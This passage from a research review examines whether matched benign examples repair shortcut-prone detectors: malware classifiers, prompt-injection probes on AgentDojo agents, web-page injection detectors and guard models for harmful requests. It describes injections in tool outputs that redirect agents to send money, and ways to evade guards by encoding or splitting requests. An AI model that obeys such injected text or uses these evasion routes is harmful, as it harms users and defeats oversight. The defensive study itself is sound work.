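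The two classes also had to use the same packers. In another experiment, the benign training files came from four packers and the malicious ones from the other five. When the researchers swapped the packers between the classes for the test, the detector was at most 12.6% accurate, because it had learned to recognise the packers. In the matched experiment, they therefore drew packed files of both classes evenly from all nine.

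Full matching led to more false positives on unpacked benign files. All the malware in the study was packed, so the benign training files all had to be packed too. In the data from real use, a detector trained this way flagged 16.2% of unpacked benign files, compared with 3.2% for a detector whose benign training files were all unpacked. With unpacked malware, the team could have matched the classes without leaving out unpacked benign files. In a later experiment, they compromised by using a benign set that was half packed, which gave a false-positive rate of 9.7% and a false-negative rate of 5.3%.

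The matched detectors still relied on shortcuts and failed on some unfamiliar packers. When the researchers left one packer out of training, the false-positive rate on its files was between 5% and 17% for six of the nine packers, but 44%, 47% and 83% for the others. Even the better results depended partly on a new shortcut. Most packers leave the headers of embedded archive files intact, and in the lab data 28,765 benign files had these headers, but only 2,428 malicious files did. The detector had therefore learned to treat the headers as a sign that a file was benign. It did badly on two of the three difficult packers because few of the files packed with them had such headers. The third packer removed version information that the detector also used.

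A detector trained on the lab-packed files missed about 42% of packed malware from real use, where criminals often write their own packers. Detectors were also easy to fool on purpose. The researchers added snippets of data common in benign files to 2,494 malicious files that a detector had caught, and 2,483 of them then got past it.

In the last test, the team wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program and used it on both malicious and benign files. A detector trained on these files was still 72.7% accurate, mainly because the benign files in the dataset happened to be larger. When they removed file size and a related measure of randomness, and chose the remaining features from a balanced sample, accuracy fell to 50% because encryption had left nothing else for the detector to learn.

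Commercial products had the original shortcut of treating packing as a sign of malware. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed files to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines. Six machine-learning engines that analyzed the files without running them flagged 67% to 92% of the packed benign files, depending on the engine and the packer.

### What the gains depended on

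The improvement was usually larger on tests aimed at the matched feature than on wider tests.

| Case | Test aimed at the matched feature | Wider test |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Differences in false-positive rates fell by 29% on template sentences | Much less change on real comments of all lengths than on short ones |
| Film reviews (BERT) | Up 9 points on edited reviews | Up 4 to 5 points on three other sites |
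| Inference pairs (insertions only) | Up 4 points on insertions | Down 14 points on negations |
| Generated images (ResNet-50) | Up 13 points on images compressed to quality 95 | Up 11 points on average across generators |
| Malware | False positives fell from 99.8% to 16.0% with nine known packers | 83% false positives on one packer left out of training |

Reporting only the middle column would make matching look more reliable than it was. Shire and Kim's hard negatives showed a similar gap between curated and external prompts.

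Researchers who matched one feature at a time had to know the artefact in advance. Dixon and colleagues had to identify the affected terms, and groups they overlooked did not benefit. Aghakhani and colleagues knew about packing but not about the archive headers. Kaushik and colleagues did not need a list of shortcuts, because their editors left most of each review unchanged. But their method needs editors who think of many ways to change a label, and Joshi and He showed that it works less well without that variety. For harmful requests, experts may find it easier to list kinds of harm than accidents of data collection, although attackers will keep finding kinds that are not on the list.

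Variety helped most when it covered the ways new data would differ. Training on nine packers was enough for some unfamiliar packers but not for others, and adding more edits of the same few types helped little. The image study probably got good results on its wider test partly because a program can set compression and size exactly for both classes, which nobody can do with the phrasing or tone of a request.

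Matching also works only if the classifier still has real evidence to learn from. Generated images still contained traces of the generator after the researchers matched the files, so the detectors could learn those instead. The fully encrypted programs contained no usable sign of what they did, so no choice of benign examples could have helped. Harmful requests are more like the images, because they normally have to state what the author wants. But an attacker who encodes a request or spreads it over several messages can hide much of that evidence from a classifier that sees only one message.

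## Do matched distractors repair detectors of prompt injection?

An instruction to send a payment is harmless when the user gives it but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. A detector of prompt injection therefore cannot judge the request by its wording alone, and it may rely on shortcuts such as position and formatting. But matched benign examples are easy to make here, because researchers can run the same simulated task with and without an attack. Kale and Vishwanath did this for six open language models and measured the benefits and drawbacks of matching.

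### Seven numbers that nearly pass the usual test

AgentDojo simulates four applications: banking, Slack messaging, travel booking, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. An agent completes its user's task through tool calls, and the benchmark places injections in the data that the tools return. Kale and Vishwanath combined user tasks with attacker tasks, using six attack templates, and also ran the user tasks without an attack. They collected about 23,000 runs from each of six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters: two from the Qwen family, two from Nemotron, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B.

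The probes classify individual moments in a run, each just before the agent acts. Under the standard labels, a moment is positive if the tool output the agent has just read contains injected text. The negatives are the other moments in the same attacked runs, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on to an ordinary output. The standard data contain no clean runs. Besides the injection, positives therefore differ from negatives in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

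To see how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on just seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes, which read the model's activations instead, scored 0.97 to 1.00.

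The four position numbers alone reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, because AgentDojo places its injections at predictable points. The lengths accounted for the rest of the baseline's performance, since an injection usually makes a tool output longer. Against clean twins, which occur at the same point in the same task, the baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Li, Fan and Zhuang had found the same weakness using four numbers and one web agent.

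### One bill, five versions

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the agent has just opened the file. Kale and Vishwanath prepared five versions of situations like this, differing only in what else the file contains. For each version, the table gives the share of cases that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, as a median across the six models. It covers only applications that the probes had seen in training, and the first row counts only attacks that the agent carried out.

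| Version | Added to the file | Correct verdict | Standard probe flags | Matched probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | An instruction to send money elsewhere, in a formatted block addressed to the agent | Flag | 100% | 99% |
| Plain-text attack | The same instruction without the block | Flag | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twin | Nothing | Pass | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | The same block with a notice about a rescheduled meeting | Pass | 98% | 11% |
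| Harmless instruction | A sentence asking a colleague to bring a laptop to a workshop | Pass | 90% | 33% |

The standard probe caught the attacks, but it also flagged most of the harmless versions. It ranked attacks above their harmless versions with a median AUROC of 0.87, so it did respond to the injection to some extent. But at this threshold, the moment in the conversation was usually enough to trigger a flag, even without an injection.

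Kale and Vishwanath also trained the matched probe on clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks. They included the remaining moments of the clean runs so that benign examples appeared at every position. They did not train any probe on harmless instructions.

### Better data or a better classifier?

The two probes in the table also use different training methods. The standard probe is a linear layer trained by gradient descent for five passes through the data. The matched probe is a logistic regression that penalizes large coefficients and weights the examples so that both classes have equal total weight. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, Kale and Vishwanath also trained the logistic regression on the standard data.

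| Probe | AUROC against clean twins | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| Logistic regression, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 91% |
| Logistic regression, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 95% |

An attack is "successful" if the agent carried it out, and a probe "stops" one by flagging it. The last column uses a stricter threshold than the others, which flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

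The new classifier accounts for 12 of the 16 percentage points gained in the last column and nearly half of the gain in AUROC. The new data account for two thirds of the fall in flagged twins and almost all of the fall in flagged look-alikes. Changing the data alone helped every model. The share of twins flagged fell from 41–80% to 4–27%, and the share of look-alikes flagged fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. All three probes scored close to 1.00 on the usual test, so a developer could not have used it to choose between them.

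For each model, Kale and Vishwanath needed to add only roughly 1,500 to 1,950 benign examples to between 12,457 and 18,588 standard negatives. The resulting data are not strictly matched in proportion, since only about 3% of the negatives show the block in the newest tool output, whereas three of the six attack templates use it. The block therefore still predicts an attack in the training data, which may be why some false alarms on look-alikes remain.

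Probes may also succeed in familiar applications partly because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts. In banking, for example, every theft sends money to the same account number, which a probe could learn to recognise. New applications do not share these details, and the matched probe's AUROC against twins in those applications was 0.92.

### Why both kinds of distractor were necessary

Training on twins mainly removed the position shortcut, while training on look-alikes mainly removed the formatting shortcut, so the probe needed both. A control showed that twins worked because of their position. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions lowered the share of twins flagged from 57% to only 45%, whereas adding twins lowered it to 22%.

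Adding twins to the training data cut false alarms on harmless instructions from 85% to 50%. Adding look-alikes instead cut them to 42%, and adding both cut them to 26%. No probe had trained on such instructions, so the probes must have learned more than how to recognise the added examples. Adding plain-text attacks as positives then raised the false-alarm rate to 33%, perhaps because these attacks are also bare requests, but it also raised the share of plain-text attacks flagged from 92% to 96%.

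In new applications, the probe stopped fewer successful attacks when the added training examples included look-alikes. At the stricter threshold, set on the training applications, adding only clean runs raised the share of these attacks stopped from 76% to 97%, while adding the full set, including look-alikes, raised it only to 82%. However, the probe trained with only clean runs added still flagged 65% of look-alikes at the default threshold. The comparison is also incomplete because Kale and Vishwanath do not report how many normal outputs each version flagged at the stricter threshold, and a probe that flags more of everything will stop more attacks.

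### New applications and unfamiliar formats

Kale and Vishwanath simulated a product the probe had never seen by training on two of the four applications and testing on the other two, for all six combinations. The matched probe still raised few false alarms, flagging a median 6% of twins and 10% of look-alikes, compared with 70% and 94% for the standard probe.

The matched probe detected fewer plain-text attacks, flagging 58% at the default threshold while the standard probe flagged 95%. This was largely because its scores were lower overall in new applications, so fewer attacks reached the threshold. It still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more often than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. But a team launching a monitor in a new product has few known attacks to help it choose a better threshold. Training on three applications instead of two changed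 the AUROC for formatted attacks by at most 0.04.

The results also depended on the model. When each probe's threshold was set to flag 5% of clean twins, matching raised the share of attacks caught from 78% to 96% for Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4. It made no difference for gpt-oss and slightly lowered the share for both Nemotron models. For Qwen3.5, the two probes caught only 23% and 31% of attacks.

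Another way to set the threshold, which requires no attacks, is to choose the score that flags 1% of the new application's normal traffic. With this method, the standard probe stopped 87% of successful attacks in new applications and the matched probe only 74%. The matched probe did worse on five of the six models, all except Gemma-4. Kale and Vishwanath explain that a threshold this strict is above the scores of most clean twins but below those of most successful attacks. The standard probe's shortcut therefore causes few false alarms, and removing it helps little.

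The agents ignored many of the attacks that the matched probe missed. For four models, the agent carried out 1% to 8% of the missed attacks, compared with 21% to 49% of the caught ones. Judging by raw detection rates alone would therefore overstate the danger of a miss, except with gpt-oss and Gemma-4.

Matching also transferred only partly to other formats. The matched probe still flagged 49% of look-alikes in two other attack formats in familiar applications, and 21% in new applications. Without matching, the same classifier flagged 92% and 69%. Training on look-alikes in every known format might close the gap, but attackers can invent new formats. The experiment also used fixed attack templates, so it did not test the probes against someone who rewrites an attack until it passes.

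### What the false alarms cost

A probe of this kind usually passes suspicious tool outputs to a slower second check instead of blocking them, as in Anthropic's layered system. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many of these checks a million tool outputs would need if 1% of them contained an attack.

That gives 10,000 attacks and 990,000 normal outputs. If a probe flags nearly all of the attacks and a share f of the normal outputs, then

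second checks ≈ 10,000 + 990,000 × f.

At the default threshold in familiar applications, f is about 31% for the standard probe, which gives 315,000 checks, and about 6.5% for the matched probe, which gives 74,000. At one second per check, that is 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 for the matched one. The second check would find an attack in about one in 32 outputs from the standard probe and one in seven from the matched probe.

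This comparison makes matching look better than it is, because users can choose a threshold other than the default. The table gives the median number of checks, followed by the share of successful attacks stopped.

| Applications | Threshold | Standard probe | Logistic regression, standard data | Logistic regression, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Default (0.5) | 315,000; 100% | 211,000; 100% | 74,000; 99% |
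| Familiar | 1% of training applications' traffic | 20,000; 79% | 45,000; 91% | 21,000; 95% |
| Familiar | 1% of the application's own traffic | 18,000; 86% | 23,000; 86% | 31,000; 94% |
| New | Default (0.5) | 290,000; 100% | 144,000; 99% | 41,000; 88% |
| New | 1% of training applications' traffic | 60,000; 80% | 42,000; 69% | 37,000; 82% |
| New | 1% of the application's own traffic | 23,000; 87% | 26,000; 82% | 21,000; 74% |

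With the threshold from the training applications, the matched probe no longer reduces the number of checks in familiar applications, but it stops a higher share of attacks than the standard probe for the same number of checks. This advantage is uncertain for individual models, each of which had only 48 to 163 successful attacks in this test, and it was statistically clear for three of the six. In new applications at the same threshold, the matched probe was clearly better for two models and clearly worse for two.

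AgentDojo's normal traffic contains few harmless notices that look like attacks, so these figures may understate the value of matching. Kale and Vishwanath used the test sentences to project results for a new application where a quarter of normal outputs contained a harmless instruction. With the threshold from the training applications, the standard probe would need 131,000 checks and the matched probe 65,000. With thresholds set on the new application's original traffic, they would need 54,000 and 33,000. A team that set its threshold on traffic with such instructions would get a stricter threshold and different results.

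### Matching the words but not the format

The same training data helped a classifier that does not use activations, a logistic regression that Kale and Vishwanath trained on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, matching cut the share of look-alikes that the classifier flagged from 81% to 4%. In new applications, it stopped 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the application's own traffic, compared with 74% for the matched probe. With the threshold from the training applications, it stopped 38%, compared with 82% for the probe.

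Most text detectors are larger networks that developers train on public collections of prompts. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for the trigger words that such a detector had learned. They trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on about 61,000 benign examples and 15,700 injections, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged had become a trigger. They then used GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,000 benign texts, each containing one to three of these tokens chosen at random, and retrained the detector from scratch with the new texts included.

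To test the result, they built NotInject, a set of 339 benign sentences. They compared each word's frequency rank in attacks with its rank in benign prompts, filtered the candidates with a language model and three human reviewers, and kept 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The table shows the share of examples that each version of the detector classified correctly.

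| Training data | NotInject | Other benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 more attacks in 17 formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With 1,000 benign texts around trigger tokens | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| With both additions | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The second row shows what can happen when developers add variety to one class only. Li and Liu noticed that formats such as emails and spreadsheets were rare among their attacks, so they generated more attacks in those formats. The detector then caught more attacks, but its false-positive rate on NotInject rose from 25% to 36%. When they added the benign texts, the rate fell below 25% and the detector remained better at catching attacks.

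The generator's writing style could be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. GPT-4o-mini wrote the extra attacks, the benign training texts and the NotInject sentences, using the same prompt template for the last two. The detector could first have learned to associate GPT-4o-mini's style with attacks, and then to associate sentences generated from that template with safety. Shire and Kim likewise found that adding hard negatives fixed false alarms on prompts resembling the added ones but left most false alarms on external prompts.

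InjecGuard did much worse on the material that an agent actually reads. Liu found that it returns the same scores as PIGuard, which flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, and those false alarms would interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. Li and Liu had matched vocabulary, but the format of the text still triggered false alarms. AgentDojo presents its outputs as labelled fields, and removing the labels lowered the false-positive rate in one test from 20.0% to 6.7%, while recall stayed near 74%. Removing the labels still did not make the detector usable, because it caught only 3.0% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign outputs.

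A detector from the developer Horizon-Labs led Liu's comparison on both agent benchmarks. It was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. At the same 1% rate, it caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources. The detectors differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that training examples should have the same format as the text the detector will screen.

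### When the trigger words change sides

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) gave attacks and benign prompts the same three-part structure. Each prompt begins with an ordinary request to an application, such as a question about a film, continues with a transition, and ends with an instruction that is malicious in attacks and harmless in benign prompts. They used GPT-4o to generate both classes for six kinds of application. They then trained detectors called CaptureGuard for three of these, using InjecGuard's public data and the new prompts.

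CaptureGuard missed at most 0.15% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 2.05% of benign prompts when tested on new prompts from the same generator as its training data. It did worse on outside data, passing 79.0% of the benign prompts in NotInject, compared with InjecGuard's 87.3%, and catching 54.8% of the injections in BIPIA.

The dataset's construction may have replaced one shortcut with another. Kholkar and Ahuja had GPT-4o rewrite the transitions in attacks to avoid common trigger words, but they deliberately put trigger words from NotInject into the transitions of benign prompts. A detector could therefore do well on the generated test set by treating trigger words as a sign of a benign prompt instead of an attack, without judging the final instruction.

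InjecGuard's results on this benchmark are consistent with such a reversal. In five of the six applications, it flagged at least 98% of the benign prompts and missed at least 98% of the attacks. A detector with no useful information could not be wrong so consistently, so something in the data must separate the classes almost perfectly in the opposite direction. Trigger words could be the reason, but InjecGuard had let through most NotInject prompts, which contain the same words. The evaluation may instead have misread the detector's labels. Either way, these figures are weak evidence about how InjecGuard would treat ordinary users.

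### Restyling only the attacks

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a classifier that judges each sentence of a tool output in light of the user's request. The classifier combines two vectors, one representing the sentence alone and the other representing how much the sentence changes the representation of the request and document as a whole. The agent then sees the document without the flagged sentences.

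The training data matched benign sentences to attacks in two ways. The benign sentences came from the same documents as the attacks, and a program inserted each attack at a random sentence boundary so the classifier could not recognize it by its position. To prepare the classifier for attackers who rephrase, the researchers then had a language model rewrite each attack in seven styles, including polite prose, an invented dialogue, a code comment and a numbered procedure. They left the benign sentences unchanged.

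The table shows results for different weights of the rewritten attacks in training. "Tasks" is the share of user tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack, and "attacks" is the share of attacks that succeeded when another language model could revise them repeatedly. The AgentDyn benchmark has longer and more varied tasks than AgentDojo.

| Weight of rewritten attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
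|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

At a weight of 10%, the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks because the filter removed so much of what it needed to read. Unmatched styles could explain this. If numbered procedures and code comments are much more common among the attacks, the classifier can learn to remove them wherever they occur, and AgentDyn's GitHub tasks contain many of both.

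A second experiment makes that explanation less certain. Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier on attacks whose numerical representations they had shifted slightly, without rewriting the text in new styles. Task completion on AgentDyn again fell sharply, to 6.7% at a weight of 10%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from training the classifier to flag anything near an attack. Rewriting benign sentences in the same seven styles would show how much the styles add to the loss, but the researchers did not try it.

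### Paired web pages at scale

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, applied clean twins to web pages on a much larger scale. They built 38,675 pairs, and in 32,187 of them the injection came from a live website. They trained a small text detector to classify each page and also to score the attacked page higher than its twin, by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = λ · ln(1 + e^(m − f(attacked) + f(clean)))

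Here f is the detector's score before conversion to a probability, m is the desired gap between the two pages' scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If m is 2 and the attacked page scores 3 points higher than its twin, the penalty is 0.31λ. If both pages score the same, it is 2.13λ. A feature that contributes equally to both scores cancels out of the difference, so it cannot reduce the penalty.

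The detector wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40% of clean pages, depending on whether it read the page as HTML, as simplified text or as an outline of the page's elements. GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model that received only instructions, flagged 13.8% to 15.1%. This difference doesn't show how much pairing helped, because the small detector had also trained on pages from the same collection. A fair test would compare it with the same detector trained on unpaired pages.

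Chen and colleagues also relied on clean twins without look-alikes, the combination that left the formatting shortcut in place in Kale and Vishwanath's experiment. Chen and colleagues' privacy measures may have added a source artefact, because a language model rewrote sensitive content on each page but the injection was left unchanged. An attacked page may therefore contain one passage in a different style from its surroundings, while its twin does not. Inserting unrewritten harmless passages from live websites would test whether the detector depends on that difference.

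## Do matched distractors repair guards that judge harmful requests?

A prompt injection is added to an otherwise harmless document, so researchers can make a matching clean version by leaving it out. A harmful request usually has no removable part, so a developer has to write or find a different request in the same style to match it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) retrained a guard model on nine combinations of harmful and harmless prompts to see what it learned from each. The starting point was that guards respond both to a request's harmful aim and to how openly the request states it.

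Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each, stating the same aim indirectly, directly and bluntly. Karne used 450 of the requests for training and the other 197 for testing, so no version of a test request appeared in training. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, then reset its threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat.

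The table gives averages over three training runs. "Indirect harmful" is recall on 105 indirectly worded test requests, which the guard needs to catch because the chatbot behind it does not reliably refuse them. The outside tests are 24 sets of harmful prompts that the guard had never seen, and the last column covers five related sets among them.

| Harmful training examples | Benign training examples | Indirect harmful, caught | Indirect harmless, flagged | XSTest harmless, flagged | Outside tests, caught | Family of five, caught |
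|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | None | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts and OR-Bench | 3.5% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55.3% | 36.1% |
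| Three wordings | Three wordings and OR-Bench | 91.4% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44.1% | 3.5% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, harm-word prompts, distillation | 87.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% | 23.4% |

### Indirect wording under one label, then both

Training on the harmful requests in their original wording, alongside ordinary WildChat prompts, raised the guard's recall on indirect requests from 24% to 42%. But the guard also learned a new shortcut, treating alarming words as a sign of harm, because none of the harmless training prompts contained them. False alarms on XSTest, whose harmless questions do contain such words, rose from 0.4% to 13.7%.

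Replacing the original requests with all three wordings raised recall to 98%. But indirect wording now appeared only under the harmful label, and the guard flagged 16% of harmless prompts when they were worded indirectly, compared with 0.7% when they were left as users wrote them.

Karne then rewrote 450 of the harmless prompts in the same three wordings, making them matched distractors that share the harmful prompts' directness. False alarms on indirect harmless prompts fell to 1.1%, while recall on indirect harmful ones remained at 89%. The guard was trained on 1,350 benign examples both before and after, so the improvement did not come from having more of them.

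Recall on the outside tests fell from 64% to 55%, but this overstates the loss. Those tests contain only harmful prompts, so when a guard treats indirect wording as a sign of harm, every indirect prompt it flags counts as correct. Some of the 64% probably came from this shortcut, which the matched prompts removed. The 24 outside test sets are also less varied than their number suggests, because 21 are versions of requests from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench.

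### What the OR-Bench prompts taught the guard

A developer might instead try to reduce false alarms with hard negatives. OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse safe prompts, is a ready-made collection of them. Karne added 1,350 OR-Bench prompts to the benign training examples.

With the three wordings on both sides, this lowered XSTest false alarms by only about one percentage point. Recall fell from 55% to 44% on the outside tests, the level of the untouched guard, and from 36% to 3.5% on the family of five. When Karne added the same prompts to the plainer training set, which had harmful requests only in their original wording, recall on indirect requests fell from 42% to 3.5%.

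Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench prompts are indirect requests on sensitive topics, and many attacks have the same style. Training on many such prompts labelled safe taught the guard to discount that style even when the request was harmful.

Another of Karne's training sets had the same number of examples as the set with OR-Bench, but its 1,350 extra benign prompts were 450 safe requests containing harm words, each in three wordings. Recall on the outside tests was 53% with this set and 44% with the OR-Bench set. More benign examples or longer training therefore cannot explain most of the loss, which must come from something about the OR-Bench prompts themselves.

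### Harm words and the distillation term

Those harm-word prompts addressed the remaining shortcut, which was vocabulary. Adding 450 of them reduced XSTest false alarms from 9.4% to 6.8%. Adding all 1,500 that Karne had lowered the rate only to 6.7%.

Karne then added a distillation term. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, and here the untouched guard served as the model to imitate, but only on harmless examples. Qwen3Guard gives each prompt a probability of being safe, unsafe or controversial. For every harmless example, the training loss includes the penalty

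w · Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / tₖ)

where sₖ is the retrained guard's probability for verdict k, tₖ is the untouched guard's, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the untouched guard rates a harmless prompt 90% safe, 5% unsafe and 5% controversial, and the retrained guard rates it 70%, 20% and 10%. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.17. If the two guards agree, it is zero. The untouched guard is a good model to imitate here because it rarely flags harmless prompts.

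Adding the harm-word prompts and the distillation term cut XSTest false alarms from 9.4% to 4.8%. Each contributed roughly half of the fall, although XSTest has only 250 safe prompts and the confidence intervals overlap. Together, the additions lowered recall on the family of five tests by 13 percentage points. The guard also remained much more sensitive to harm words than it was before any retraining.

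The harm-word prompts could not replace ordinary benign prompts in training. When Karne used them as the only benign examples, the guard scored 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts close to 1. Keeping false alarms on ordinary traffic at 1% then required a threshold of 0.9995, which reduced recall on indirect harmful requests to 40%. Training only on difficult benign examples gives a guard little basis for classifying everyday requests as safe.

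### Retraining compared with a looser threshold

A developer could also catch more harmful requests by lowering the untouched guard's threshold. Karne's figures for several thresholds allow a comparison of the two options.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts flagged | Indirect harmful, caught | XSTest harmless, flagged | Outside tests, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1% | 24% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Untouched | 2% | 45% | 1.6% | 53% |
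| Untouched | 5% | 62% | 8.0% | 62% |
| Three wordings on both sides | 1% | 89% | 9.4% | 55% |
| With harm-word prompts and distillation | 1% | 88% | 4.8% | 52% |

On the outside tests, the untouched guard flagging 2% of ordinary prompts did about as well as the last guard in the table flagging 1%, with a third as many false alarms on XSTest. Retraining therefore helped on those tests about as much as flagging one more ordinary prompt in every hundred. For a busy product, that is still a large reduction, since 10,000 fewer of every million ordinary prompts would be flagged.

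Retraining improved the guard on indirect requests like those in training more than any change to its threshold could have. Even at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, the original guard caught only 68% of these requests. But the same rewriting process produced the training and test versions, so the result is weaker evidence about indirect requests from other sources.

The harmful and harmless examples also came from different sources. All the harmful requests came from benchmarks, while WildChat supplied the ordinary benign prompts, the threshold-setting prompts and two of the three false-alarm tests in the main results. In an earlier attempt, Karne took the benign examples from OpenAssistant, another public collection of conversations. Every guard's threshold then rose above 0.99, and the guard trained on harmful requests in their original wording did worse than the unmodified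 guard. The guards had apparently learned what benign prompts from one collection look like. A company using this method would therefore need benign examples from its own traffic.

### Llama Guard 3

Karne repeated five of the versions, including the untouched guard, on Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 and found a stronger version of the same pattern. Training on harmful requests in three wordings raised recall on indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts in the same wordings cut this to 1.3% and lowered recall to 91%.

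The vocabulary shortcut was worse in this guard, which flagged 30% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on three wordings under both labels. The harm-word prompts and distillation reduced that to 13%. They also raised recall on the outside tests from 44% to 48%, whereas they had slightly lowered recall in Qwen3Guard. The trade-off between false alarms and outside recall therefore differs between guards.

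The repeat did not include OR-Bench, so the evidence that OR-Bench prompts do damage comes from one guard. For both guards, a single chatbot, Gemma-4-31B, determined which requests counted in the main recall figure. All the requests were single messages in English. Language models wrote and checked the different wordings, and people validated only a sample.

### Does a style under one label always become a shortcut?

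Karne concludes from these results that, in general, a style becomes a shortcut when it appears under only one label. Indirect wording in the harmful examples and alarming words in the original requests fit this rule. The OR-Bench result fits less well, because indirect wording already appeared under both labels when Karne added the OR-Bench prompts to the matched set.

The matching condition given earlier explains this case better because it compares proportions. With three wordings on each side, a third of the harmful examples and a third of the benign ones are indirect, so indirect wording has a weight of ln 1 = 0. If every OR-Bench prompt counts as indirect, adding them raises the benign share to two thirds, and the weight becomes ln(0.33/0.67) = −0.69, which makes indirect wording evidence of safety. In the plainer set, OR-Bench made up half of the benign examples. If 5% of the original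 harmful requests were indirect, the weight would be ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30, which would help explain the much greater damage.

Proportions do not explain everything. If the guard with OR-Bench in its matched set had learned a single weight on indirect wording, its recall should have fallen on all indirect requests, but it still caught 91% of those from Karne's own rewriting process. It must have distinguished those requests from OR-Bench's indirect ones. The rule is therefore more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one, since a developer cannot easily predict which styles a guard will treat as separate.

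*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, provides a test with a more easily defined feature, the writing system. In an early design, the developers translated only their harmful examples into other languages. The guard learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and classified a Chinese sentence about nice weather as unsafe with near certainty. The developers then translated benign examples too, covering 46 languages.

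They describe the repair as only partial. On a multilingual benchmark, the smaller of their two guards still wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in the Indic group and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian group. They compare these rates with 4.3% for English, but that figure comes from a different set of benchmarks. In their table of multilingual results, the English rate is 22.1%, which fits the overall average they report. The rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean together (22.5%) and for Arabic (22.9%) were almost the same as for English, so balancing the labels may have removed most of the bias against non-Latin script itself.

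The high rates in the other two groups need a different explanation. The developers attribute them to a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 29% of the Indic training data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45% of the English data. But the share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean was only 25%. A shortage of harmful examples in a language should also make the guard less likely to flag text in that language. A feature can evidently cause false alarms even when it appears under both labels and is more common among benign examples.

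### Other recipes for benign data

The idea of giving harmful and benign examples the same style is older than these guards. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains 50,050 harmful and 50,050 benign direct requests. GPT-4 wrote the benign ones to resemble harmful requests in keywords or topics. The researchers then used one tool to rewrite both kinds as jailbreak-style prompts, producing 82,728 harmful and 78,706 benign examples. The benign jailbreak-style prompts are matched distractors because they went through the same process as the attacks.

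The researchers used samples of this data to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They were training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests itself, rather than a separate guard to judge them, but the chatbot could learn the same shortcut. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the chatbot refused benign jailbreak-style prompts.

| Safety data in training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Benign look-alikes refused | Older jailbreak templates that succeeded |
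|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Harmful parts only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
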